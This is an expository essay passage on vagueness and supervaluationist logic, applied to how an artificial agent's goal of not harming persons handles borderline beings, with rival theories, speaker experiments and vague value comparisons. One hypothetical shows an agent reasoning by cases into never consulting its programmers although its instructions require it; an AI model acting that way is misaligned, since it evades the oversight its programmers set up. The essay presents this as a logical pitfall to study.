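Programmers might want to go further and remove the vagueness from the goal by replacing "person" with "determinately a person". If the orders of vagueness end somewhere, enough repetitions of "determinately" will make any statement exact. But Fine warns that penumbral connections may be lost. The blob of colour is pink or red, but it is neither determinately pink nor determinately red. On the wide set only p is determinately a person, so under the new goal harming q and r would score 0 and harming p would score 1. The agent would treat the borderline beings as if they clearly weren't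 persons.

### Williamson's objection and Keefe's reply

Supervaluationists usually identify truth with super-truth, which is truth on every admissible reading. Williamson objected in *Vagueness* (1994) that if "admissible" is vague, super-truth is vague too, and the theory has explained the vagueness of "person" with another vague notion. If "admissible" is exact, a sharp line separates the clear persons from the borderline ones.

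Williamson argued that repeating D probably does not avoid a sharp line. Define D\*A as the infinite conjunction of A, DA, DDA and so on. If D\*A is true at a boundary, then DA, DDA and all the rest are true there. So A, DA and all the rest are true at every boundary the first boundary admits, which makes D\*A true at those boundaries too. Therefore, if D\*A is true, it is determinately true, and axiom 4, which fails for D, holds for D\*.

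*Supervaluationism, Dynamic Supervaluationism, and Higher-Order Vagueness* presents the argument as showing that D\* has no borderline cases at all. That conclusion also requires the step from "not D\*A" to "determinately not D\*A", which holds if any boundary that admits another is admitted by it in return. Fine's boundaries don't meet this condition, because the last row of the table admits the first but the first doesn't admit the last. So in Fine's system D\*A is determinately true whenever it is true, but it may fail to be true without determinately failing to be true.

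Williamson left supervaluationists a way to accept the result. D\* might be vague even though nobody can express its vagueness using D\* itself. According to Varzi, he compared this to a cloud, which is exactly as long as itself but doesn't therefore have an exact length. A second operator would be needed to express the vagueness of D\*, and a third to express the vagueness of the second.

Rosanna Keefe took up this suggestion in *Theories of Vagueness* (2000). In Keefe's view, "admissible" belongs to the metalanguage, the language theorists use to talk about words like "person". The metalanguage is also vague, so theorists need a further language to describe its vagueness, and the series of languages has no end.

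Keefe can then solve the sorites for "admissible" in the same way as the one for "person". The premise in the "admissible" case is that if "person" may begin to apply to the embryo at one moment, it may also begin to apply a millisecond earlier. This is false on every way of making "admissible" exact, because each one has an earliest admissible starting point.

This treats every order of vagueness alike, but it has drawbacks. *Supervaluationism, Dynamic Supervaluationism, and Higher-Order Vagueness* points out that no language in the series can express the claim that all the languages in it are vague. Varzi adds that people use "true" and "definitely" without assigning them to levels, for instance when they say that everything John believes is true. He also takes up Fine's point that "truly a person" has borderline cases because "person" does. Keefe's account seems to reverse this order,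 explaining the higher-order vagueness of "person" by the vagueness of "true".

Keefe's reply also leaves a programmer with a regress. A program's list of admissible readings either contains {p, q, r} or omits it. The programmer can store two lists and record that it is unclear which is right, but the choice of those two lists is then exact.

### Fara's argument

Delia Graff Fara (2003), in *Gap Principles, Penumbral Consequence, and Infinitely Higher-Order Vagueness*, raises a problem even for someone who accepts infinitely many orders of vagueness. The problem starts from the usual explanation of why a sorites series seems to have no sharp boundary, which Fara formulates as a "gap principle". Under this principle, if two beings are neighbours in the series, it is never the case that one is determinately a person and the other is determinately not.

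The boundary between the determinate persons and the rest seems equally vague, so supervaluationists need a gap principle for "determinately a person" and another for each further order. A being is a D-person if it is determinately a person, a DD-person if it is determinately a D-person, and so on. Under the second gap principle, a DD-person is never next to a being that is determinately not a D-person.

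Fara also uses the inference from A to DA ("determinately A"). If truth is super-truth, "determinately" means much the same as "it is true that", and it seems impossible for a statement to be true when it isn't true that it is true.

These assumptions contradict each other on any finite series. Pretend that p, q, r and s differ so little that they form a sorites series, with p clearly a person and s clearly not:

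1. Since s is not a person, it is determinately not a person. By the gap principle for "person", r is not a D-person.
2. So r is determinately not a D-person. By the gap principle for "D-person", q is not a DD-person.
3. So q is determinately not a DD-person. By the gap principle for "DD-person", p is not a DDD-person.
4. But p is a person, so by the step from A to DA it is a D-person, hence a DD-person, hence a DDD-person.

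Cobreros (2011), in *Supervaluationism and Fara's argument concerning higher-order vagueness*, quotes Fara's illustration of the problem with gap principles. The left hand holds the first member of a series and the right hand holds the last. Each gap principle forces the right hand to move one place to the left and pick up a new borderline case. A series of four requires three such moves, but only two members lie between the hands.

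A longer series still leads to a contradiction, but the argument needs more gap principles. In the incubator example, where the series runs from a single cell to a three-year-old child in steps of a millisecond, it would need more than a hundred billion, and the last would contain "determinately" about that many times. One could doubt whether anyone has a reason to accept that last principle, especially as Fine thinks our intuitions run out after the second or third order. But a supervaluationist who stops earlier has to say at which order the vagueness ends and a sharp line begins.

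Keefe gives another answer, which uses a hierarchy of languages. If D expresses only the first order of vagueness, the gap principle for "D-person" needs a different operator, one that belongs to the next language up. Varzi notes that the argument then fails at its second step.

### Three kinds of validity

The other replies reject the step from A to DA by changing what it takes for an argument to be valid. An argument is normally valid if it preserves truth, but supervaluationists can understand this in several ways, of which Varzi distinguishes seven. The main dispute about D concerns three:

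- An argument is globally valid if, whenever its premises are true on all precisifications, so is its conclusion.
- It is locally valid if, on each precisification where its premises are true, its conclusion is true as well.
- It is regionally valid if, for each precisification, whenever the premises are true on all the precisifications it admits, so is the conclusion.

Global and local validity coincide for arguments with one conclusion and no D, as Incurvati and Schlöder (2021) note in *Meta-inferences and Supervaluationism*. The choice between them therefore affects any rule that involves indeterminacy, but not an agent's ordinary reasoning about persons and harms.

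The step from A to DA ("determinately A") is globally valid, because a statement that is true on all precisifications is determinately true on all of them. As a result, reasoning by cases can fail even when the reasoning within each case is globally valid. Suppose the agent must consult its programmers whenever it is indeterminate whether a being is a person, and q is a borderline case. The agent reasons that if q is a person, then q is determinately a person, so it needn't ask. If q is not a person, then q is determinately not a person, so again it needn't ask. The agent therefore never asks about q, even though its instructions require it to.

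Keefe would repair conditional proof and similar rules by adding D. For instance, if B follows from A, we may conclude "if DA, then B" but not "if A, then B". Varzi replies that DDA follows from A by two uses of the step from A to DA, so the repaired rule yields axiom 4, "if DA, then DDA", which higher-order vagueness was supposed to make false.

Varzi therefore recommends local validity. On the reading {p, q}, "q is a person" is true and "q is determinately a person" is false, so the step from A to DA is not locally valid and Fara's argument fails at its first step. Local validity preserves all the classical rules, including reasoning by cases. Williamson had objected that it makes no use of super-truth, which supervaluationists identify with truth. Varzi answers that people often reason from premises that are not super-true, and that local validity can define global validity. An argument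 from A to B is globally valid if and only if the argument from "A is super-true" to "B is super-true" is locally valid.

Cobreros finds local validity unsatisfactory because it preserves truth on a single precisification, where every statement is either true or false, so this kind of truth has no gaps. Global truth has gaps but is exact, so it leaves no room for higher-order vagueness. Regional truth has gaps and can also vary between precisifications.

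Cobreros shows that the gap principles are consistent on this view by giving a small model for a series of four tall and short men. The model also fits the four beings exactly. The precisifications are numbered because two of them agree about who is a person but differ about which other precisifications are admissible.

| Precisification | Persons | Precisifications it admits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | 1, 2 |
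| 2 | p, q, r | 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | p, q | 3 |
| 4 | p, q, r | 4 |

All the gap principles that Fara's argument needs are true on precisifications 1 and 2, so they are regionally true at 1. The first line of the argument also holds there, since r is not a D-person on either precisification. But the second line requires r to be determinately not a D-person. This is false on precisification 2, which admits 4, where r is a D-person, so the argument fails at its second line.

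In Fara's picture, the right hand doesn't have to move. A borderline case need not be a determinate borderline case, so r can be a borderline case for more than one boundary at once. Cobreros thinks this matches experience, because people often disagree about whether something is borderline and seldom find a clear borderline case. Other gap principles mirror these and start from "determinately not a person", and a series needs at least five members to satisfy both kinds.

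Regional validity doesn't restore all the classical rules. "A, but not determinately A" is still a contradiction, but its negation is not a logical truth, so proof by contradiction fails for statements that contain D, the "determinately" operator.

Incurvati and Schlöder describe regional validity as the emerging consensus, but they don't accept it. They think the step from A to DA is central to the meaning of "definitely". They also report that Elia Zardini has derived a higher-order paradox without that step, so giving it up may not be enough. Their own proposal keeps global validity and drops axiom K, which states that if D(if A then B), then if DA then DB. An agent using their logic could still infer DB once it had established both DA and D(if A then B), but not always when it was only supposing that DA.

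## Objections, rivals and tests with speakers, 1994 to 2026

Philosophers who argue about "determinately" assume that an agent should look for super-truth when it checks a statement against its readings. Many other philosophers reject that assumption. Some of their objections matter only to logicians, but others would change what an agent does with a goal such as avoiding harm to persons.

### A first person at no particular stage

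Suppose programmers tell the agent to put a label on the least developed person among p, q, r and s. Each of the three readings of "person" picks out a different individual. The agent can be sure that one of these three is the correct one to label, but none of them is determinately correct.

Critics find it hard to accept that an existence claim can be true without a witness, a particular thing that makes it true. In the incubator example, "some millisecond is the first at which there is a person" is super-true, although no millisecond is determinately the first. Dinis (2017) writes in *Old and New Approaches to the Sorites Paradox* that such a claim seems to postulate a sharp boundary after all.

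Supervaluationists reply, as Fine did about "bald", that the claim that there is a cutoff does not single out any particular stage. Similarly, it can be certain that some lottery ticket will win even though no particular ticket is certain to win. The comparison is limited because a draw eventually selects a winning ticket, but nothing will ever select a millisecond as the cutoff.

For an agent, a missing witness is a serious problem only when an instruction needs a single target, and programmers can often reword such instructions. An agent cannot determinately obey "sound the alarm at the moment a person first exists", but it can obey "have the alarm sounding from the moment a person first exists" by starting early enough for every reading. Similarly, an agent that has to protect the least developed person can protect all the candidates, p, q and r.

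"Or" raises the same difficulty, because we normally expect a true "or" statement to have at least one true half. In the earlier choice between harming p and harming both q and r, the readings disagree about which act is best. Each reading counts the persons harmed, so on each reading one of the acts is at least as good as the other. It is therefore super-true that one of the two acts is best, but not super-true of either act that it is best. An agent that waited for a determinately best act would never choose, even though it could prove that there is a best act.

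Roberts's *Supervaluationism Without Gaps* proposes to remove this objection by treating super-truth as sufficient for truth but not necessary. Every statement, including "q is a person", is then either true or false, and every true "or" statement has a true half, though it may be indeterminate which half. The answer to the sorites still works, because it needs only the principle that super-false statements are false.

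Roberts also recovers the principle that "Mark is bald" is true if and only if Mark is bald. Supervaluationists who accept truth-value gaps have to reject this principle when Mark is a borderline case, because they hold that he is either bald or not bald, but that neither "Mark is bald" nor "Mark is not bald" is true.

A carelessly written program could do damage by removing q's protection. It might test "q is a person" for super-truth and store the result as "not true", which another part of the program then treats as "q is not a person". But "q is not a person" would have failed the same test.

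Williamson anticipated Roberts's version in 1994 and argued that it makes supervaluationism indistinguishable from the view that vague words have hidden sharp boundaries. Roberts denies this. The agent's table of readings is the same whoever is right, so its programmers can leave the question open as long as the program never treats "not determinately a person" as "not a person".

### Making a word exact without changing its meaning

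Fodor and Lepore object to precisifications themselves. They argue that if precisifications must keep pink and red separate because of what the words mean, then precisifications must respect every truth that holds because of what words mean.

They introduce Al, who has hair on one ninth of his head, and suppose that there is no fact of the matter about whether such a man is bald. No discovery about the world or about English could show that he is definitely bald, so it is part of the meaning of "bald" that Al is a borderline case. But every precisification makes "Al is bald" either true or false. They argue that this violates a truth of meaning, just as a reading on which some red things are pink does. If they are right, and if the meaning of "person" makes a ten-week embryo a borderline case, then no precisification of "person" is a reading of that word.

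Fine said in 1975 that making a word more precise differs from changing its meaning because it preserves the truth values that statements already have. Fodor and Lepore answer with two examples of calendar reform. If we skip a day, so that the third of next month is a Tuesday instead of a Monday, "Tuesday" applies to different days but keeps its meaning. If we adopt a six-day week in which Wednesday follows Monday, the meanings of the day names change. In their view, a change preserves meaning if it preserves truths of meaning, even if it alters the clear cases.

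Supervaluationists have a better reply, which uses the operator D ("determinately"). "Al is neither determinately bald nor determinately not bald" is true on every admissible reading, including those on which "Al is bald" is true, so no admissible reading conflicts with the truth about Al. Fodor and Lepore would probably object that a reading on which Al is bald does supply a fact of the matter. They also argue that if truth on a reading is not a kind of truth, it is a mystery why truth on all readings should amount to truth.

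Even if the objection defeats supervaluationism as a theory of English, an agent could still use the readings. Fodor and Lepore accept that we can stipulate what counts as what for some purpose, as when a government counts ketchup as a vegetable in school lunches. Programmers could treat each reading as a rule for what counts as a person for the goal's purposes.

The ketchup example also shows the drawback, since stipulations can ignore clear cases and connections in meaning. The programmers would then need some other reason to keep the penumbral connections. They have one for the seven copied minds, because the minds are exact duplicates, but it is less obvious that every connection has such a reason.

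### What the rivals say about a borderline person

Williamson's own theory, epistemicism, holds that q either is or is not a person, but that nobody can find out which, because the cases on either side of the boundary look the same to us. Alxatib and Pelletier, in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, compare it to taking one of the supervaluationist's precisifications and declaring it correct. An agent that accepted this theory would treat the status of q as a fact that no further study could reveal.

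Dinis reports two complaints about epistemicism. The meaning of a word normally depends on how people use it, and nobody uses "heap" as if one grain could make the difference. Epistemicists also say little about how a word comes to have one exact boundary rather than another.

MacFarlane's *Vagueness as Indecision* adds an objection about communication. If there are eleven apples of different sizes on a table and someone asks for "the large one", you hand over the biggest. If they ask for "the four large ones", you hand over the biggest four. Speakers can evidently move the boundary of "large" to suit their purposes, and hearers can follow. If "large" had a hidden cut-off at 87, 88 or 89 millimetres and neither person knew which, the cut-off couldn't help to explain how they understand each other.

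MacFarlane holds that vagueness is indecision about where to draw a line. For example, a supervisor in an apple-sorting plant points to an apple and tells a new worker, "That's a large one." The worker can already see how big the apple is, so the supervisor is proposing a plan for using the word "large" rather than reporting the apple's size. The worker agrees by adopting the plan. If "person" works the same way, an agent that asks its programmers whether q is a person is asking them to decide, not to report a fact.

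The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives speakers much less freedom. It argues that if you learn your ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy", you learn that you do not know it is seaworthy, and you should stop believing that it is. On this view, a programmer who confidently answered "yes" about q would be going beyond the evidence or changing the meaning of the word.

Theories of degrees of truth allow q to be more of a person than r without being fully one. Suppose "q is a person" is true to degree 2/3 and "r is a person" to degree 1/3, matching the share of the three readings on which each is true. An agent might like to count harm to q as two thirds of a harm to a person. Under the usual rules, set out in *Contradictions at the borders* (Ripley 2011), the degree of "not A" is 1 minus the degree of A, and "A and B" takes the lower of its parts' degrees. Fine's objection about the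 blob applies here too, since "r is a person and q is not" comes out true to degree 1/3 although it is super-false.

Subvaluationism counts a statement as true if at least one admissible reading makes it true, and false if at least one makes it false. Supervaluationism requires all admissible readings to agree. So for a borderline case q, subvaluationists count "q is a person" and "q is not a person" as both true. The conjunction "q is a person and q is not a person" is still only false, because no reading makes it true. Subvaluationists therefore have the opposite trouble with "and", since two true statements can have a false conjunction.

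Subvaluationism has some appeal as a rule for protecting beings. An agent that protects anything that is a person on at least one reading will protect p, q and r, much as an agent using Yudkowsky's cautious test for nonpersons would. But the agent can adopt this policy without calling "q is a person" true. If it calls that statement true by the subvaluationist rule, it must also call "q is not a person" true, and might take that as permission to harm q.

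Two further logics use truth tables with a middle value, the approach that Fine rejected in 1975. In Strong Kleene logic the middle value means "neither true nor false", while in the Logic of Paradox it means "both". The theories differ as follows about a borderline person:

| Theory | q is a person | q is a person or is not | q is a person and is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervaluationism | neither | true | false |
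| Epistemicism | true or false, unknowably | true | false |
| Degrees of truth, with q at 0.5 | half true | half true | half true |
| Subvaluationism | both | true | false |
| Strong Kleene | neither | neither | neither |
| Logic of Paradox | both | both | both |

Fine's later theory does not fit in the table. In *Vagueness: A Global Approach* (2020), he holds that indeterminacy belongs to a range of cases and never to one case alone. In his new logic, it is a contradiction to deny "q is a person or q is not a person", but one can consistently deny the conjunction of that sentence with the same sentence about r.

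The logic evaluates statements at different "uses" of the language, some of which are compatible with each other. "Not A" is true at a use only if A is not true at any use compatible with it. Suppose there are two compatible uses, and the blob of colour between pink and red is pink at one and red at the other.

At the use where the blob is pink, "the blob is not red" isn't true, because the blob is red at a compatible use. So "the blob is red or not red" fails there. At the other use, "the blob is pink or not pink" fails for the same reason. The two "or" statements are never true together, so we can deny their conjunction in this logic.

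Fine drops the operator D because he proves that, under very general conditions, a language containing it cannot describe a sorites series in the way he wants. An agent using his logic could not keep a list of borderline persons. It would also lose some ordinary reasoning, which is a serious loss for a machine that has to reason about what it may do. At the use where the blob is pink, "the blob is not both pink and red" is true, but "the blob is not red" does not follow. Likewise, an agent that knew an act was harmful, and that it was not both harmful and permitted, could not always conclude that it was not permitted.

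### Asking speakers

These theories make different predictions about what people will say of a borderline case. In *On the psychology of vague predicates*, Bonini, Osherson and colleagues (1999), including Williamson, tested some of these predictions with 652 students at Italian universities. Some students gave the smallest height that makes it true to say that a man is tall, while others gave the greatest height that makes it false. Other versions of the questions left out "true" and "false" and asked when a man is tall or not tall.

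Alxatib and Pelletier average the results over two trials for each wording. The heights were 178.9 and 165.7 centimetres when the question included "true" and "false", and 179.9 and 161.9 when it did not. The students apparently would not apply either description to heights within these gaps of 13 and 18 centimetres.

If people used subvaluationist truth, the two ranges should have overlapped. Supervaluationism predicts the gap between them, but Bonini and colleagues explained it by ignorance. They proposed that people think "tall" has a sharp boundary, don't know where it is, and would rather withhold the word than misapply it. They also objected that introspection reveals no sharp line around the borderline cases. Alxatib and Pelletier replied that it reveals no sharp line between tall and not tall either.

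Alxatib and Pelletier ran an experiment with 76 undergraduates at Simon Fraser University. Each student saw a picture of five men in a police line-up, from 5′4″ to 6′6″ tall, and marked four statements about each man "true", "false" or "can't tell". The man in the middle was 5′11″.

| Statement about the 5′11″ man | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
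| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

The first two rows are evidence for truth-value gaps. About 45% of the students denied that the man was tall, but only 25% affirmed that he was not tall. If "not tall" covered everyone who falls short of "tall", the two figures should be about the same. Ignorance doesn't explain the difference very well either, since few students chose "can't tell".

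In the third row, more students accepted the contradiction than rejected it. This is awkward for supervaluationism, which implies that nobody is ever both tall and not tall. Fine had dismissed such statements in a single sentence as surely false, and epistemicists also have to call them false.

Subvaluationism does not explain the answers either. Of the 34 students who accepted "tall and not tall", only one accepted both "tall" and "not tall" as separate statements. Eleven rejected both, and 19 accepted one and rejected the other, so 30 of the 34 called at least one half of the statement false.

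Ripley found similar agreement in an experiment with 149 undergraduates at the University of North Carolina. They saw seven pairs of shapes, each a circle and a square. In the first pair the shapes were as far apart as the screen allowed, and in the last they touched. Each student rated one sentence for all seven pairs, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). One version read "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square".

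Most students gave at least one pair a 6 or a 7, and the most common highest rating was 7. The average rating peaked at only 4.1, for the third pair, because students disagreed about which pair deserved the highest rating. The average is therefore misleading when it seems to show the half-truth that degree theories predict. The ratings of 76 students rose towards the middle of the series and then fell. Only 14 students rated every pair 1, as people should if they think that no contradiction is ever even slightly true.

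To test whether people change the meaning of "near" halfway through the sentence, Ripley gave some students a shorter one, "The circle both is and isn't near the square", which uses "near" only once. The responses followed much the same pattern, which counts against the idea that "near" shifts its meaning as "you" does when a speaker turns to someone else. Ripley leaves open two kinds of explanation. The students may not really have been agreeing to a contradiction, or they may have been agreeing to a true one.

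Alxatib and Pelletier give an explanation of the first kind, which keeps the supervaluationist's readings. They suggest that "tall" can mean either "tall on every reading" or "tall on at least one reading", and that listeners normally choose the more informative meaning. This makes both "he is tall" and "he is not tall" false of a borderline man. But "tall and not tall" would then be true of nobody, so listeners turn to the only interpretation that makes sense, "tall on at least one reading, but not on every reading", which is what makes someone a borderline case.

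The experiments suggest that super-truth fits people's use of simple statements better than their use of contradictions. All the participants were students, and "tall" and "near" each depend on a single scale. People may be more careful with "person", because a lot can depend on whether it applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites work by Diana Raffman in which a minority of fluent speakers drew a sharp line between yellow and orange, so not everyone recognises the same borderline cases.

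The results still matter to an agent that learns its goal from what people say. It shouldn't infer "not a person" from someone's refusal to say "person", since many students refused to call the man either tall or not tall. And if a programmer tells it that q "is and isn't a person", the programmer probably means that q is a borderline case, so the agent shouldn't discard the answer as nonsense.

### Readings as voters

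In November 2026, List and colleagues compared supervaluationism with its rivals by treating them as voting rules. Each perspective, which for a goal would be a reading, classifies every statement as true or false. A rule then combines these verdicts into an overall one. In the table below, statements about the copied mind replace the letters in their example:

| | The copy is a person | Switching it off is harm | The copy is a person and switching it off is harm |
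|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 1 | true | true | true |
| Reading 2 | true | false | false |
| Reading 3 | false | true | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |
| Reading 1 as dictator | true | true | true |
| Supervaluationism | neither | neither | neither |
| Subvaluationism | both | both | both |

Majority voting contradicts itself here. It accepts that the copy is a person and that switching it off is harm, but it rejects the two together. List and colleagues ask which rules meet five conditions:

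- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives a result for every combination of classical readings.
- **Consequence-closed truth:** anything that follows from statements the rule counts as true also counts as true.
- **Global unanimity preservation:** if the readings agree about every statement, their shared verdict is the overall verdict.
- **Sentence-wise independence:** the overall status of a statement depends only on the readings' verdicts about that statement.
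- **Sensitivity:** each reading makes a difference to the result in at least one possible case.

They prove that supervaluationism is the only rule that meets all five conditions. The proof uses "winning" sets of readings, whose agreement is enough to make a statement true overall. Independence and consequence-closure together imply that a set that wins for one statement wins for all.

Suppose A is true on every reading in one winning set and B is true on every reading in another, so that both statements are true overall. "A and B" must then be true overall too, but it may be true only on the readings in both sets. So the overlap of two winning sets must also be a winning set. If we keep taking overlaps, we reach a smallest winning set, and the rule counts a statement as true exactly when it is true on every reading in that set. Sensitivity requires this set to contain every reading, because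 a reading outside it would never affect whether a statement counts as true.

If we also require classical truth, so that every statement is either true or false and never both, no rule can meet all the conditions. If we drop sensitivity, the only rules left are dictatorships, in which the overall verdict is always that of one particular reading. Whenever we divide the readings into two groups that disagree, the overall verdict must follow one of them. If the smallest group that can settle the verdict had two or more members, we could divide it and get a smaller one, so it must have only one. List and colleagues connect the result with epistemicism, the view that one reading is correct though we may never know which. The same theorem yields Kenneth Arrow's result that any voting system that combines people's preferences and meets a few modest conditions must make one voter a dictator.

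The theorem is persuasive only if its conditions are reasonable, and some are less reasonable than others for the readings of a goal. Unrestricted domain is doubtful because clear cases and penumbral connections limit how far admissible readings can vary. List and colleagues show that majority voting is consistent if the readings can be ordered from left to right so that, for every statement, all the readings that accept it are on one side of all those that reject it. They suggest that a single vague word might produce such an ordering.

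The three readings {p}, {p, q} and {p, q, r} can be ordered so that, for simple statements such as "q is a person", those that make the statement true are all on one side of those that make it false. But "q is a person and r is not" is true only on the middle reading. A majority therefore accepts that q is a person and that r is not, but rejects the conjunction. A majority also rejects each particular boundary by two votes to one, although all three readings accept that there is a boundary somewhere. Majority voting thus makes the missing-witness problem worse, since supervaluationism only leaves each boundary indeterminate.

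Consequence-closure matters in practice when an agent has to deal with many borderline beings at once. Suppose a plan would kill 100 of them, and each of 100 readings counts a different one as a person and the other 99 as nonpersons. In this artificial case, an agent that accepts any statement true on at least 99% of the readings would conclude of each being separately that it is not a person, even though the plan kills a person on every reading.

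List and colleagues calculate how high the threshold must be to prevent such contradictions. Let k be the size of the largest set of statements that cannot all be true together, but could be if any one were removed. Accepting only statements that more than (k − 1)/k of the readings support then prevents contradictions. In this case k is at least 101, because there are 100 statements that a being is not a person and one statement that some being is. With 100 readings, a statement therefore passes the threshold only if all of them support it.

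Global unanimity preservation is hard to object to. But the programmers may have chosen the wrong words, and agreement among the readings shows only that those words settle a question.

Independence is much harder to defend for goals, because it leaves out how much is at stake on each reading. Switching off the seven copies harms seven persons, one or none, depending on the reading, while injuring one technician always harms one. If there were only two copies, switching them off would harm two persons, one or none, and each reading would still rank the plans in the same order. Independence therefore requires the same overall comparison in both cases, although an agent might reasonably care whether it risks killing seven persons or two.

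In practice, sensitivity lets any single reading make a statement indeterminate by differing from the others. That seems too much influence for a reading that is only doubtfully admissible. But dropping sensitivity while keeping the other four conditions just restricts this influence to a smaller group of readings, and the programmers have to decide which readings belong to the group.

The programmers also have to decide whether they need classical truth. If they want a yes or no answer to every question about persons, and they accept the theorem's other conditions, they are committed to a single reading. This result holds for any finite number of readings. With infinitely many, other rules exist, but nobody can explicitly construct them. The agent's need to act does not by itself commit the programmers to a single reading, because the agent can injure one technician rather than switch off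 the copies without declaring that the copies are persons.

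## Vague comparisons of better and worse, from 1997

An agent that hasn't settled whether the copied minds are persons still has to compare outcomes. If its goal is vague, "better" is vague too. Since 1997, philosophers have argued about whether this vagueness explains why some choices are hard.

### What all the rankings share

Under each precisification of an agent's goal, "better than" gives a complete ranking of outcomes, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. "X is at least as good as Y" is super-true if X ranks at least as high as Y under every precisification.

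The super-true comparisons also form a transitive ranking, because if no reading ranks X below Y and none ranks Y below Z, then none ranks X below Z. But the ranking is usually incomplete. For example, when the agent scored acts by the number of persons harmed, the readings settled five of six comparisons.

The same idea works for gambles. Economists call a gamble with known probabilities a lottery. Its expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to a classic theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent ranks lotteries by the expected utility of a single utility function if its preferences are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, worked out what happens without completeness. A 2002 draft of the paper,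 signed with the pseudonym Manolo, states the two remaining conditions as follows:

- **Independence:** if lottery L is at least as good as lottery M, then mixing each of them in the same proportion with any third lottery preserves the comparison.
- **Continuity:** if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and the sequences approach L and M, then L is at least as good as M.

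Suppose the possible outcomes form what mathematicians call a compact space, as any finite list does. Then a transitive preference meets both conditions if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

L is at least as good as M if and only if E_L(u) ≥ E_M(u) for every u in U,

where E_L(u) is the expected utility of L according to u.

The proof is geometrical. Independence implies that the comparison between L and M depends only on the differences between their probabilities. The differences that favour L, or at least don't count against it, form a convex cone, and continuity makes it closed. Such a cone is the intersection of half-spaces, each of which corresponds to a utility function.

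An agent whose preferences have gaps can still meet all the other conditions of the classic theorem. If it does, it behaves exactly as if it had a set of readings and accepted only the comparisons on which they all agree.

The shared ranking only partly determines the set U. The ranking stays the same if we multiply one of the utility functions in U by ten, or add to U an average of two functions already in it. We therefore can't use the ranking to determine whether more is at stake on one reading than on another.

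In 1962, Robert Aumann had instead looked for a single utility function that respects every comparison the agent does make. Dubra and colleagues prove that one always exists under their conditions, but nobody can recover the original preference from it. If programmers gave an agent only this function, the agent could compare any two options but would have no record of where the readings had disagreed.

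The theorem doesn't explain why a preference has gaps. The draft mentions indecisive individuals and groups whose members want different things. If neither of two outcomes is determinately better, it may be indeterminate which is better, or false that either is.

### The small-improvement argument

Suppose you have a box of goods to give away, and can take it either to an arts charity or to a charity for homeless people. Neither choice seems better. If they were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice, but adding a few more goods to the arts donation doesn't seem to settle the matter. Joseph Raz and several other philosophers have used cases like this to argue that two options can fail to be better, worse or equal:

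1. Neither donation is better than the other.
2. A slightly larger arts donation is better than the original arts donation.
3. The larger arts donation is not better than the homeless donation.
4. So the two original donations are not equally good either.

The last step works because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. In the 2022 collection *Value Incommensurability*, Andersson and Herlitz call this the most influential argument for incommensurability. They use that term for any case where none of the three usual comparisons determinately holds.

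John Broome proposed in 1997 that such cases are just cases of vagueness. Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, defends this view with a simple model. One scale measures what each donation does for the arts and another how much suffering it relieves. The overall value of a donation is a weighted average of the two, but nothing settles the exact weights.

Williams supposes that the arts donation scores 20 on the first scale and 0 on the second, while the homeless donation scores 0 on the first and 25 on the second. The weight on the arts can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The sweetener below adds 1 to the overall value of the arts donation.

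| Weight on the arts | Arts donation | Arts donation with sweetener | Homeless donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 | 9 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 13 | 10 |

The arts donation is better on some admissible weights and worse on others, with or without the sweetener. The donations are equal at only one weight, 5/9 or about 0.556. The sweetener lowers that weight to about 0.533, so the arts donation is now better on a few more of the admissible weights. The sweetener would have to be more than 7 to make the arts donation determinately better.

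On this model, no complete ranking makes all three premises of the small-improvement argument true. If neither donation is better on some complete ranking, they are equal on that ranking, so the larger arts donation is better than the donation for the homeless and the third premise is false. A supervaluationist can say that the premises are still tempting because it is not super-true of either donation that it is better, and people easily infer from this that neither is.

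### The collapsing principle

Raz's side can reply that some options really are neither better, worse nor equal. Broome calls this "hard" incommensurateness, and calls the kind that consists only of vagueness "soft". Almost everyone agrees that "better" is somewhat vague, so the dispute is over whether the hard kind exists as well. Broome's original argument against it used what he called the collapsing principle:

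If it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then it is true that X is better than Y.

Under Broome's principle, a comparison can't be false in one direction and merely indeterminate in the other. He intended the principle to hold for every comparative, including "redder" and "more dangerous". The idea is that any advantage X has over Y in the respect being compared should be enough to make X better in that respect.

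In *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, Elson illustrates the argument with jobs. A philosophy job is better than a banking job that pays $10,000 a year and worse than one that pays $1 million. Suppose that banking jobs in some salary range between these are neither better nor worse than the philosophy job, nor equally good. It is hard to believe that a single dollar marks the top of this range, so take a banking job that is a borderline case between being in the range and being above it. In either case, the philosophy job isn't better. By the collapsing principle, the banking job is then better, so it wasn't a borderline case. The principle therefore rules out a range with vague edges. Broome concluded that there is vagueness but no hard incommensurateness.

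Erik Carlson argued in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004) that the principle is dubious. In one of his examples, which Elson retells, two philosophers, Alf and Beth, are equally able except that Alf is slightly better at rhetoric. Beth is clearly not the better philosopher. But it may be indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher, and so whether Alf is better than Beth. Broome replied that this assumes the kind of indeterminacy the principle rules out.

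Elson's own counterexample needs only an ordinary borderline case. Elson prefers large countries for holidays but doesn't care about size otherwise, so Russia gets no extra credit for being larger than the United States. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. If they are equally good in every other way, we can give a country 1 point if it is large and 0 if it is not:

| Country | France does not count as large | France counts as large |
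|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 0 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 1 |
| China | 1 | 1 |

It is super-false that Ireland is better than France, and indeterminate whether France is better than Ireland. The collapsing principle implies that France is better, which on these scores requires France to be large. But when we compare France with China in the same way, the principle implies that France is not large. So accepting both the principle and the scores leads to a contradiction.

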